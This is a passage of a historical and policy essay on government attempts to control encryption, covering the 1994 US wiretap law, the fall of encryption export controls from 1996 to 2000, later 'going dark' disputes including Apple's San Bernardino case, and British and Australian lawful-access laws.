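- isolate a suspect's calls and let the police intercept them, without picking up anyone else's;
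- isolate the numbers that the suspect called or received calls from;
- deliver both to the police at a location away from the company's premises;
- do this without the suspect noticing, and while protecting other customers' privacy.

The wiretap law required an employee of the telephone company to switch on each tap. This safeguard did not keep the Salt Typhoon hackers out of carriers' networks three decades later. A court could fine a company up to $10,000 a day for disobeying an order to comply with the law.

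Earlier drafts covered everyone who provided electronic communications, which according to the committee meant "every business and institution in the country", and would have barred companies from introducing any service that police could not tap. The final act applied only to common carriers, companies that carry calls for the general public. Police could not dictate the design of a network or forbid a new feature, and the industry would write the technical standards. A court could order a company to comply only if police had no other reasonable way to make the tap and available technology made the tap possible.

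Congress authorised $500 million to adapt equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995. If the government did not pay to adapt a piece of equipment, it legally counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay to make newer equipment comply, although they could ask for help when compliance was not reasonably achievable.

Congress exempted "information services" from the act, including email, online services such as America Online, and internet access providers. Police with a court order could still intercept their traffic, but the companies did not have to design their systems to make this possible. The National Research Council calls this exemption an essential part of the compromise that let the bill pass. The act also exempted cash machine networks, card payment systems and bank transfers. The committee reasoned that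 these networks had caused police no trouble, and that investigators could already get the financial information under banking law. Banks had won their exemption from the encryption export controls on similar grounds.

Under the act's encryption clause, a carrier must decrypt a call only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The carrier has to give the police only the scrambled signal if customers use their own scramblers, or if it sells them an encryption service but keeps no key. The House committee confirmed that carriers were free to offer a service for which they kept no key. It added that the bill did not address Clipper and that nobody should read it as a step towards limiting encryption. The clause is still in the US Code.

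### Why the wiretap law passed

The simplest explanation is that Congress could make a rule for telephone companies that their customers could not avoid. Carriers already answered to a federal regulator, their switches and wires were in the United States, and callers could not move to a telephone company outside the law. Having few suppliers helps a government only if customers have no alternative, and buyers of encryption had alternatives. AT&T, the best-known maker of encrypted telephones, cooperated with the government, but it also sold versions without escrow, and anyone could write encryption software.

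The comparison is also limited because CALEA was compulsory and Clipper was voluntary. Clipper failed to win customers, and Congress never voted on whether to require it. CALEA's encryption clause is the nearest evidence of how Congress would have voted. In the year NIST adopted Clipper, Congress was willing to make carriers redesign their networks but protected encryption that carriers could not undo. Its members may have opposed compulsory escrow, or they may only have wanted to keep that dispute out of a bill they could pass. Either way, the clause suggests that a bill to require Clipper would have been much harder to pass than CALEA.

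Public money probably mattered more for removing a financial risk to carriers than for what it bought. Carriers knew in 1994 that they would not have to rebuild their existing networks at their own expense, although Congress had not yet provided any of the $500 million when the National Research Council published its study in 1996. Clipper had no equivalent for ordinary buyers, who would pay for the chip and get no benefit from the escrow.

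Concern about exports helps explain why industry fought Clipper but bargained over CALEA. American telephone companies sold local service to customers who could not switch to a foreign company to avoid a wiretap rule. Telephone switch makers did sell abroad, but CALEA required them only to supply carriers with the necessary features at a reasonable price. Computer and electronics companies feared that Clipper would lead foreign buyers to see their products as open to American surveillance. Americans also declined to buy Clipper, which concern about exports does not explain.

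CALEA's biggest advantage was probably that police could already wiretap telephones. The FBI's director testified that the bill would give police no more and no less access than they had always had. Clipper's supporters made a similar argument, but it was weaker. Telephone companies had always been able to listen to calls on their own lines, so keeping those lines tappable took no existing privacy away from callers. People bought encrypted telephones so that nobody else could hear their conversations, and escrow reduced that privacy. It also required the government to hold a key for every buyer in advance, whereas a traditional wiretap begins with a suspect. The poll results fit this account better than a general revolt against surveillance, since the public preferred privacy to wiretaps but this did not stop CALEA, which left the telephone working as before.

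CALEA therefore counts against the strong claim that governments cannot restrict infrastructure people depend on. Congress imposed a design rule on the telephone network, one of the country's most heavily used technologies, and the rule has lasted. A defender could reply that the act did not really restrict telephones, because callers lost nothing they relied on. That reply is fair, but it supports only the narrower claim that governments struggle to weaken the function people depend on. Clipper shows again that a restriction can fail even when few people depend on the technology. Few customers of the companies that opposed it used encryption yet, so the companies were defending a market they expected to have.

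The weak form fits better, because dependence shaped CALEA's terms. Carriers got four years to comply and protection for equipment already installed, and they kept the right to introduce new services. But dependence also brought internet services under the wiretap rule, once people had come to use them in place of the telephone. In 1994 Congress put the established telephone network under the rule but exempted young online services to avoid holding back their growth. It also let the Federal Communications Commission extend the act to any service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. The commission later added internet telephony and broadband access, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2009). The encryption clause covered these services as well,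 so their providers had to make calls available to the police but did not have to decrypt anything for which they held no key.

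## How United States export controls on encryption fell, 1996 to 2000

By 1996 the Clipper chip had found few buyers, but American companies still needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. The Clinton administration used those licences to keep pursuing what the Clipper chip was meant to provide, encryption that police could read with a court order. Most software companies wanted to sell one version everywhere, so a condition on exports would also affect American customers. By January 2000 the administration had stopped requiring police access as a condition of export and had dropped most of the licensing.

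In May 1996 the National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls step by step without abolishing them. Its committee wanted products that used DES, with its 56-bit key, to be easy to export, and wanted officials to raise the key-length limit as computers got faster. In return, vendors would give the government their full technical specifications in confidence. The remaining controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. The committee did not tie any of this to key escrow, which it thought the government should test but not yet promote.

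### Stronger keys in exchange for key recovery

The administration accepted the 56-bit figure but made key recovery a condition. Vice President Al Gore announced the plan on 1 October 1996, and President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026 on 15 November. The Commerce Department's export office published the details on 30 December, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). What a company could export now depended on the product:

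- Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could still go abroad after a single government review.
- Products with key recovery could use keys of any length. The exporter had to name someone acceptable to the government to hold the spare keys, which could be a private company or sometimes the customer's own organisation.
- Products with 56-bit keys and no key recovery could go abroad until the end of 1998, if the manufacturer submitted a plan to develop and sell products that had it. Officials would renew this permission every six months, provided the company had met the plan's milestones.
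- Anything stronger without key recovery generally still needed a licence, which officials considered case by case.

The order also moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control, under which officials normally had to consider whether similar products were available abroad. Clinton exempted encryption from that requirement because he had determined that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad.

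Customers who bought 56-bit products under the two-year permission would still be using them in 1999, after it had expired, so the rule let vendors continue to maintain those products. Vendors could also apply for licences to sell existing customers more copies, in proportion to the number already installed. Officials were planning for a dependence on 56-bit products that did not yet exist and that the permission would help create.

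### Weak and strong editions

Netscape, the leading maker of web browsers, offered two editions of its browser. The National Research Council describes a free download, limited to 40-bit keys because foreigners could get it too, and a boxed edition for North America with keys of up to 128 bits. Downloading was easier, so the weaker edition was far more common even in the United States. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American buyers could replace, though the council's committee expected that many never would.

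Meanwhile, amateurs were getting better at breaking 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to decrypt a test order sent to Netscape's online shop, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1996 an MIT student did the same in as many days with one $83,000 computer, and a year later a Berkeley graduate student needed three and a half hours with 250 machines.

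Banks got relief first, as they had in earlier decades. In May 1997 the Commerce Department allowed exports of home-banking software with keys of any length, and browser makers then built export editions that switched to 128-bit encryption when they connected to an approved bank. A customer in Paris could therefore have 128-bit encryption when banking online but only 40-bit encryption when ordering from a bookshop. The Business Software Alliance, which represented large software companies that wanted the controls lifted, forecast that at least 46 million Americans would be shopping online by 2000, according to Microsoft's *HighTech CEOs Release Studies on ECommerce and Encryption at BSA Forum*.

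Vendors also tried to put a price on the controls:

- In 1993 the Business Software Alliance told Congress that $6 to $9 billion of American companies' revenue was at risk.
- The Software Publishers Association, another trade group opposed to the controls, cited a survey that had found $160 million in known losses for 1993.
- In 1995 the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 companies including IBM and AT&T, predicted that by 2000 the controls would endanger $3 to $6 billion a year in encryption products and $30 to $60 billion in the computer systems sold with them.
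- In April 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank that urged the government to drop the controls at once, estimated losses of $35 to $96 billion over five years. It included slower growth in other industries and savings that businesses would miss.

Much of the spread comes from how lost sales are counted. If a foreign company rejected Lotus Notes, a program for office collaboration, because its encryption was weak, Lotus lost the whole price of the program, although encryption was only a small part of what the customer wanted. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, reports a similar gap between estimates for key escrow. The institute thought the cost of a key escrow system would add up to $44 billion over five years, or almost $9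 billion a year, whereas the Congressional Budget Office had put the cost to consumers at $200 million to $2 billion a year.

In fiscal year 1998 the government received 1,753 licence applications for encryption and denied 13, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*. The small number of denials is weak evidence of what the controls cost, because the NSA usually settled what a product could contain before the vendor applied, and some companies left encryption out to avoid the process. The industry's estimates measure only what vendors hoped to sell. Nobody seems to have estimated what it would have cost users to do without strong encryption or replace it.

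A National Research Council committee foresaw in 1996 how dependence would limit the government's choices. A company that has built its operations around a piece of software faces large costs if a later policy requires something incompatible. The committee wrote that officials might prefer to deliberate, but that their decisions matter "only during a small window of time".

### The SAFE bill

Representative Bob Goodlatte's Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill would have relaxed the export controls and stopped the government from requiring key escrow. In September 1997, one House committee rewrote it to control encryption inside the United States.

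Americans had always been free to use any encryption within the United States. On 3 September 1997, FBI Director Louis Freeh raised the possibility of requiring key recovery features in all encryption products made in or imported into the country. Nunno (1998) writes in *Encryption Technology* that many people saw Freeh's statement as a turning point in the debate, though the administration insisted that its policy had not changed. On 11 September the House Intelligence Committee adopted a similar requirement as an amendment to the SAFE bill. The House Commerce Committee rejected such an amendment by 35 votes to 16 on 24 September.

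These votes fit poorly with the idea that low dependence makes restriction easy. Online commerce was still small in 1997, yet the proposal lost by more than two to one in the committee that oversaw commerce. But another committee had just adopted it, so a domestic mandate was still conceivable. No encryption bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate in that Congress. In July 1997, Kenneth Flamm, an economist who had worked at the Pentagon, called the wider dispute an "inconclusive and unsatisfactory draw" (Flamm (1997), in *Deciphering the Cryptography Debate*).

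In March 1998 Gore wrote to Senator Tom Daschle that he wanted to negotiate with industry, not "legislate domestic controls". A month later Commerce Secretary William Daley said that the policy was right but its implementation had failed. By then the companies were better organised in opposition, as Olson's theory predicts. More than 100 businesses and associations, including Intel, Microsoft and Sun Microsystems, had formed a coalition called Americans for Computer Privacy, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*.

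Goodlatte introduced a new version in February 1999 with 204 co-sponsors, a number that later rose to 258, a majority of the 435-member House. The bill would have given the government 15 days to review a product, after which most exports would have needed no licence. It would also have required the Commerce Department to allow exports of strong encryption for civilian use wherever a foreign supplier already sold something comparable. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* recounts that five committees approved conflicting versions of the bill, and that the Armed Services and Intelligence committees' versions would have allowed strict export controls. In the Senate, John McCain, who had sponsored a 1997 bill that the administration generally favoured, introduced a more liberal one in April 1999. The administration opposed it, but the Commerce Committee approved it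 unamended in June. Neither 1999 bill reached a floor vote.

### The rules from 1997 to 2000

The administration relaxed the controls by regulation. Each relaxation still excluded the seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism (Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria).

| Change | What companies could now export | What stayed controlled |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Products of any key length made specifically for financial transactions | General-purpose products for banks, unless the maker agreed to develop key recovery |
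| September 1998 | General-purpose products of any key length to banks and financial institutions in 45 countries | Strong products for most other customers |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products to almost anyone, with no key-recovery plan; any key length to American companies' subsidiaries and, in listed countries, to insurers, health providers and online merchants | Strong general-purpose products for individuals and many foreign businesses |
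| January 2000 | Any key length to any non-government user after a technical review; retail products to governments as well | Other strong products for foreign governments |
| October 2000 | Nearly all products to any user, including governments, in the European Union and eight other countries | Code-breaking tools; many government sales elsewhere |

Gore announced the December 1998 changes on 16 September that year. They also introduced a category of "recoverable" products, such as routers and firewalls that let a company's network administrator read the traffic. Nobody outside the company held a key, but police with a court order could ask the administrator for access. The administration could therefore present the changes as a new route to lawful access, although it had stopped requiring vendors of 56-bit products to build key recovery.

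On 16 September 1999 the administration announced that it would allow exports of strong encryption to non-government users. After companies and privacy groups criticised the draft regulation, officials postponed it and widened several exemptions. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January. Officials judged whether a product was "retail" partly by its sales volume and how widely shops and websites distributed it, so a product had a better chance of escaping the remaining controls as it became more common.

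Programmers who published source code, the human-readable form of a program, no longer needed a review if they charged no licence fee or royalty for products built with it. They only had to send the government the web address or a copy. The Bureau of Export Administration (2000) also announced that foreign employees of American computer companies could work on encryption in the United States without an export licence.

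Licence applications fell by 37% in fiscal year 2000, which ended that September. The government still reviewed most strong products before their first export and required reports on some sales afterwards. Vendors therefore still had some duties to the government, as banks and telephone companies did, but these were hard to enforce on software sold online. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), one company told the Commerce Department that sellers could not verify who their internet customers were.

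### Testing the causes against the dates

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP in 1991, a free program that encrypted email with 128-bit keys. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years for exporting a munition without a licence. The case was the best-known confrontation of the period, but prosecutors closed it in January 1996, before any of these rules, without charging him. It showed that the controls were hard to enforce, but its end did not change the policy, and the rule published that December still covered encryption software that anyone could download. The rule exempted source code printed on paper, and in 1997 PGP's supporters shipped the program to Europe as books, which volunteers scanned back into working software.

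Plaintiffs in three lawsuits argued that this distinction between paper and disk violated free speech. The State Department had let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a book of encryption code but not a diskette with the same code. Karn argued that foreigners already had the code, but a federal judge in Washington considered this a foreign policy dispute outside the court's role and dismissed his suit in 1996. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, lost in 1998 but won on appeal in April 2000, three months after the government had lifted export controls on most encryption.

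Only Daniel Bernstein's case came at a time when it could have forced the change. Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and he won in a California district court, which suspended its order while the government appealed. In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled for him two to one. It held that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over what people could publish, with no firm deadlines and no review by a judge. The panel also declined to separate the rules on source code from those on finished products, so the decision threatened the whole export control system in the western states, where Microsoft and many Silicon Valley companies were based.

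Four months later, the administration announced that it would relax the controls. Two weeks after that, the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 it sent the case back to the panel because of the new regulation, and in February the Commerce Department told Bernstein he could post his code. Given the timing, the case probably influenced the generous terms for source code. It explains much less about the 1998 changes, which officials made while no ruling was in force against them, or about why officials relaxed the controls for banks and insurers first.

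In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation demonstrated a machine, built for less than $250,000, that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. It tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every possible key takes 12 seconds for a 40-bit key, nine days for a 56-bit key and six and a half years for a 64-bit key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* gives the machine's time as 22 hours and 15 minutes, but that is the time from a January 1999 run that combined the machine with nearly 100,000 personal computers.

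The demonstration probably made it easier for Gore to free 56-bit products two months later, since the NSA gave up little by releasing products that a private group could now break. But the two-year permission was due to expire that December anyway, and in April officials were already working with industry on what would replace it. The government had also left the rules unchanged after volunteers broke DES in 1997 by linking thousands of computers for five months. Nor can the demonstration explain why the government freed 128-bit keys in 2000.

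Foreign competition built up more gradually. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company whose president testified against the controls, counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries in 1997. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Officials replied that a count did not measure quality or use. A 1995 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. The National Research Council examined brochures from the Trusted Information Systems survey and found several products with badly designed keys, though it had no reason to think that similar American products were better. Henry Wolfe, a security researcher in New Zealand, rejected the claim that American products were superior in *The Myth of Superiority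 of American Encryption Products* (1998).

Official assessments of this competition changed only after the policy did. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) still called the number of countries able to make highly sophisticated encryption "small". A year later, the bureau wrote that the number was growing.

American diplomats had tried to limit that competition through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate controls on arms and goods with military uses. Until 1998 its rules let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998 the members agreed to free all products of up to 56 bits but to control mass-market products above 64 bits. If foreign availability had been the main problem, this agreement should have made the American controls easier to keep, but the administration gave them up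 nine months later. However, officials may have doubted that the new limit would hold, because members had applied the arrangement differently. Foreign rules had a clearer effect on the last step. In January 2000 companies feared that the European Union would let its firms export freely to selected countries, and that October the United States freed exports to the same markets to keep pace.

Pressure from Congress is the explanation that best fits the September 1999 announcement. By July, a majority of the House had co-sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls, and a Senate committee had approved another. By acting first, the administration kept the seven-country ban, the reviews and the licence requirements for many sales to governments, and it could change the rules again without asking Congress. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because the Bernstein ruling was only four months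 old and an announcement was due anyway, since Gore had promised in September 1998 to review the policy within a year. However, the promised review doesn't explain why the administration relaxed the controls so much.

The order of the exemptions is better evidence that dependence mattered. Banks came first, followed by insurers, health providers and online merchants, and then everyone else. Neither foreign competition nor the free-speech rulings would predict that sequence. The risk to police and intelligence work explains part of it. Banks keep records for investigators, and the administration limited the 1998 bank exemption to countries with acceptable money-laundering laws. The exemption for online merchants is harder to explain that way because they had no comparable duties, but they could not take card payments safely over a 40-bit connection. Their exemption was also harder to contain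 than the one for cash machines, because a browser that protects a card number can protect any other message.

### The case that delay had worked

The FBI and the NSA never expected to stop encryption permanently. According to *A Milestone in Encryption Control What Sank the US Key Escrow Policy*, a classified FBI report warned in 1992 that unregulated strong encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for crime. Supporters of the controls pointed out in 1996 that few foreign businesses encrypted anything and that the government could still read much of the traffic it intercepted. American companies accounted for more than half of the world's information technology sales, and hardly any foreign firm had built encryption into popular software. Free programs such as PGP were available everywhere, but they took extra effort to use, and corporate customers wanted products from reputable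 vendors.

The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, although they could not affect major foreign powers' own ciphers. The FBI told the council's committee that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products sold in the United States, too. The FBI saw this as a benefit, but Congress had never given it any power over domestic encryption.

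On this view, the retreat of 2000 ended a successful delay. DES became a public standard in 1977, and strong mass-market encryption stayed under licence for another 22 years. Weak demand partly explains the delay, since few customers saw a reason to ask for encryption before the web. The delay also left ordinary users with weaker browser encryption during the first years of online shopping, and web software kept accepting the old export keys long after the rules had changed.

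## Lawful-access demands after encryption became standard, 2001 to 2020

American companies had been free to export strong encryption for 20 months when al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. If a shock alone could revive key escrow, the attacks should have done so. Two days later, Senator Judd Gregg (2001) told the Senate in a speech on *H.R. 2500*, a spending bill, that encryption makers had a duty as citizens to help the government get the keys, under court supervision.

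In a second speech, *How to Address the Threat That Confronts Us Today* (2001), Gregg proposed that any company selling encryption anywhere should have to provide access if it wanted to sell anything in the United States. This was a serious answer to the problem of foreign companies offering encryption, but it would have done nothing about free programs such as PGP, whose distributors had no sales to lose.

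Gregg never produced a bill. His aide Brian Hart told Fisher (2001), in *Escrow*, that the senator wanted a body appointed by the Supreme Court to hold the keys, but "hasn't even really discerned how it will work yet". On 16 October, Hart said Gregg had "no intention" of introducing legislation (McCullagh, 2001, *Sen. Gregg changes his mind, won't introduce anti-encryption bill*).

Dependence on encryption was one reason people opposed the plan. Security specialists at financial firms called the plan unworkable, and cryptographers warned that it would damage trust in online commerce. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wrote to Gregg on 4 October, citing a survey of 500 business-technology professionals in which almost half the companies encrypted stored and transmitted data (CCIA, 2001). Encryption was therefore common among these companies, but about half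 did not use it this way.

The lack of a sponsor in government probably mattered more. According to HITB's *New encryption laws for e-mail unlikely* (2001), a repost of a San Francisco Chronicle article, the Justice Department did not mention encryption when it asked Congress for new surveillance powers, and no other lawmaker publicly backed Gregg. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, said that Bush's officials had watched the Clinton administration struggle with key escrow for years and would not try it again. Phil Zimmermann, who created PGP, thought a bill that was ready right after the attacks would have had a better chance. His view fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. Congress passed the Patriot Act that October, which included broad new surveillance powers but no key escrow.

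A 2003 Justice Department draft, nicknamed Patriot II, would instead have lengthened prison sentences for people who used encryption to hide a federal crime. This penalty would not have restricted the technology itself, so banks would not have had to change anything. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, had introduced a similar bill as a senator in 1998, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Activists Alarmed by Measure Aimed at Blocking Encryption*. The administration never sent the 2003 draft to Congress.

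### Encryption by default

In 2001, people encountered encryption mostly when they paid for something online. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, technology companies began to encrypt nearly everything by default.

- **Web pages.** Fewer than 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded in late 2015 were encrypted. The share was 58% by June 2017 and 81% by February 2020, according to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that gives websites the certificates they need for encryption.
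- **Phones.** In September 2014 Apple released iOS 8, which encrypted most of the data on an iPhone with a key that depended on the owner's passcode, so Apple could no longer unlock it for the police. Google announced the same for Android but took longer to deliver it. Estimates in early 2016 put the encrypted share at about 95% of iPhones and 10% of Android phones.
- **Messages.** WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for all its users in April 2016, when it had about a billion of them. It had two billion by February 2020.

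These figures show how many people used encryption, but not how hard it would have been to do without it. That would have been far harder for a bank's website than for someone changing messaging apps.

### "Going dark"

The FBI called its problem "going dark". Its director, James Comey, described it most fully in *Going Dark* (Comey, 2014), a speech at the Brookings Institution a month after Apple's announcement. He said that he wanted no new authority to intercept anything, but that the orders judges were already issuing were increasingly useless. The wiretap law of 1994 covered telephone and broadband companies but not most of the thousands of newer messaging services, and default encryption now locked investigators out of the phone itself.

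Comey also argued that police could not rely on other ways of getting evidence. They can get backups from a company's servers, but a careful criminal will turn backups off. Records of who called whom do not contain what anyone said. He doubted that a court would order a suspect to reveal a password, and even if one did, a child abuser facing 30 years in prison would rather serve 30 days for contempt. Guessing the password could also fail, because some phones erase the key after too many wrong attempts.

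The cases Comey described show how much evidence a phone can hold. In Los Angeles, text messages between the parents of a dead two-year-old proved that her mother had killed her. In Kansas, data from a phone cleared several teenagers accused of rape. But Comey acknowledged that police had been able to read the phones in all these cases. The cases therefore show what evidence investigators could lose, but not how often they were losing it.

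Comey argued that phones become more important to the police as society relies on them more. Greater dependence therefore meant that investigators lost more evidence when they could not unlock a phone, but it also made weakening encryption more dangerous.

When the FBI later tried to measure that gap, it greatly overstated it. In January 2018 Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, said that the bureau had been unable to read 7,775 devices in the previous fiscal year, more than half of those it had lawfully seized (The Washington Times, 2018). In May the FBI admitted that it had counted many phones more than once because it drew on three separate databases. The real figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, according to the Washington Post report summarised by Meyer (2018).

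The error grew as the FBI's published total rose from about 880 devices in November 2016 to 3,000 the following spring and 6,000 by September 2017, according to Techdirt's *DOJ, FBI Issuing Corrections To Statements, Testimony Containing Bogus Uncracked Device Numbers* (2018). The bureau added footnotes to old speeches and promised a new count. Techdirt, which is critical of the FBI, reported in *FBI Director Chris Wray Still Won't Shut The Fuck Up* (2022) that the bureau had still not published one in August 2022. Even 1,000 unreadable phones could include some terrible cases, so the correction mostly weakened the claim that the problem was growing rapidly.

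### The engineers' reply

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) was the best-known technical answer to lawful-access demands. It was published in July 2015 by 15 computer scientists and security experts, several of whom had taken part in the dispute over the Clipper chip. The paper began with the obvious way to give police access to encrypted messages. An app that already encrypts each message's symmetric key for the recipient could also encrypt it with a public key belonging to an escrow agent. Police with a court order would ask the agent to decrypt that second copy of the key.

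They then explained what this would break:

1. Modern systems use forward secrecy, which means that the two ends agree on a new key for each session and then delete it. Someone who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. An escrow key would have to open old messages, so a thief who stole it could open them too.
2. Many systems use a single key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. Anyone who obtained that key from escrow could forge messages as well as read them.
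3. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build the access feature into their products. More complicated software has more flaws, and these would be hard to find because police use the feature in secret.
4. The escrow keys would be worth stealing. Engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but police want access quickly, which makes both precautions impractical.
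5. Other governments would demand the same access. Someone would have to decide whether a British app with users in China must open their messages to the Chinese police.

The last point is about politics, and the group thought that it might be the greatest obstacle. A better cipher would not remove it.

Telephone networks provided evidence that access features get abused. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers used the wiretapping function of a Vodafone switch to listen to 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. When the NSA tested switches built to comply with wiretap rules, it found security problems in every one. An FBI unit's 1992 warning that at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible within three years did not come true, and by 2015 police had far more data than before.

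The argument against escrow keys is stronger for messages than for phones. An escrow key for messages could be used remotely against anyone, whereas a thief would need the phone in hand to use a key that unlocks it. *Keys Under Doormats* concedes that many companies already hold spare keys to their employees' devices. It objects that phone makers would have to verify requests from thousands of police agencies around the world and protect the keys for years. These are real difficulties, but they don't show that escrow for phones is impossible. The group also had no detailed official proposal to test, and complained about this.

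Two discoveries that year were better evidence than any forecast. Web servers and browsers still contained the weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, although American companies had not needed it since 2000. On 3 March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited it. An attacker who could intercept a connection altered its opening messages so that the server offered a 512-bit public key, which many browsers accepted because of bugs. The attacker could then break the key in hours with about $100 of rented computing time, and read or change the data sent over the connection.

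Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of encrypted web servers with browser-trusted certificates would accept the weak keys, as would 9.6% of the million most popular domains. The share of servers soon fell to 6.5%, but the share of popular domains fell only to 8.5%, and the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still listed as vulnerable a week later. In May Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on keys. It exploited a flaw in the protocol, affected every modern browser and exposed 8.4% of the top million domains.

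These percentages measure exposure, since an attacker also had to get between a user and the site. Even so, they show that a restriction's effects can last long after its repeal. Abelson and colleagues explain that website operators hesitated to drop old methods if doing so would lose them even a few percent of their customers. Because sites kept supporting the weak option for this reason, it remained available for 15 years.

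### Apple and the San Bernardino phone

On 2 December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shoot-out with police. The county, which employed the husband, owned his work iPhone and agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode.

On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software for a locked iPhone. The software had to stop the phone from erasing its data after ten wrong passcode guesses, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities. At the iPhone's hardware limit of one guess every 80 milliseconds, a computer could try them all in about 13 minutes.

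The circumstances strongly favored the government. The attack was recent, the suspect was dead, the phone's owner consented, and Apple could keep the software on its own premises. iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed, so the government had a single company to compel. In a Pew survey that month, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not.

Apple refused, arguing that the same software could be adapted to other iPhones, that prosecutors would soon ask for it again, and that Congress had never given courts this power. The worry about further requests was reasonable, since Manhattan's district attorney said his office alone had 175 locked Apple devices. The order against Apple rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other duties. On 29 February a magistrate in Brooklyn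 sided with Apple in a separate drug case, partly because Congress had considered requiring companies to give such help and had not done so.

The California court never decided the question. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because a third party had offered a way into the phone (WLRN, 2018). A week later it said it had the data and withdrew its original request. The country's biggest confrontation over encryption since the 1990s had started partly because two parts of the FBI had not talked to each other. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that one of the FBI's regular vendors had been about 90% of the way to a solution in February, but that the unit handling the phone had not asked the right colleagues.

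The FBI got little more from Congress. In April 2016 Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a draft bill that would have required a company that received a court order to hand over data in "intelligible" form or help the government make it intelligible. The draft did not dictate any design, but a company that offered end-to-end encryption could not have complied. App stores would also have had to ensure that the products they distributed could comply. The White House declined to support the draft, Senator Ron Wyden promised to filibuster it, and the sponsors did not introduce it that year. A Senate bill with similar aims was introduced in June 2020 but did not get a vote.

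A large attack, a sympathetic public and bipartisan sponsors were therefore not enough to get a lawful-access mandate through the US Congress. Dependence on encryption is a plausible reason, since nearly every large technology company took Apple's side. But the FBI paid for a way into the attacker's phone, which removed the urgency at the decisive moment, and it is hard to know what Congress would have done if the phone had stayed locked.

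### Two laws that passed

Britain and Australia relied on the same phones and apps, and both adopted laws that reach encryption.

After the Charlie Hebdo murders in Paris in January 2015, Prime Minister David Cameron said that Britain should not allow any means of communication that the state could not read with a warrant. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 was less sweeping. It lets a minister serve a "technical capability notice" on a telecommunications operator, which can include a messaging service. The notice can require the operator to be able to remove "electronic protection" applied by the operator or on its behalf.

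The limits are mostly procedural. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and must weigh how many users it affects, what it would cost and whether it is technically feasible. A senior judge acting as a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. The operator can ask for a review, and has to comply only as far as is reasonably practicable. The operator must not reveal that the notice exists.

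Unlike the American wiretap law, the British Act does not excuse a company that holds no key, and ministers declined to add an exemption for end-to-end encryption. Whether such a company must comply depends on what is "practicable", a term that companies and ministers can interpret very differently.

Parliament had to replace an emergency surveillance law that was due to expire at the end of 2016, a deadline that had little to do with encryption. A 2002 order, made before most people had a smartphone, already let British governments require operators to remove encryption that the operators had applied themselves. Lawmakers were extending an existing power, as American lawmakers had done with telephone networks in 1994. The House of Commons approved the bill by 444 votes to 69.

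Australia's Assistance and Access Act, which Parliament passed on its last sitting day of 2018, has three levels:

| Instrument | What it asks for | Must the company comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | Help of almost any relevant kind | No |
| Technical assistance notice | Help the company can already give | Yes |
| Technical capability notice | A new capability, with two ministers' approval | Yes |

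A company that defies a notice can face a fine of about 10 million Australian dollars. But no request or notice may require a company to build a "systemic weakness", which the Act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology. This includes a new ability to decrypt. The Act does permit a weakness aimed at a particular person's technology. Critics doubted that engineers could always build such a targeted weakness without endangering other users, since software that attacks one phone often works on others.

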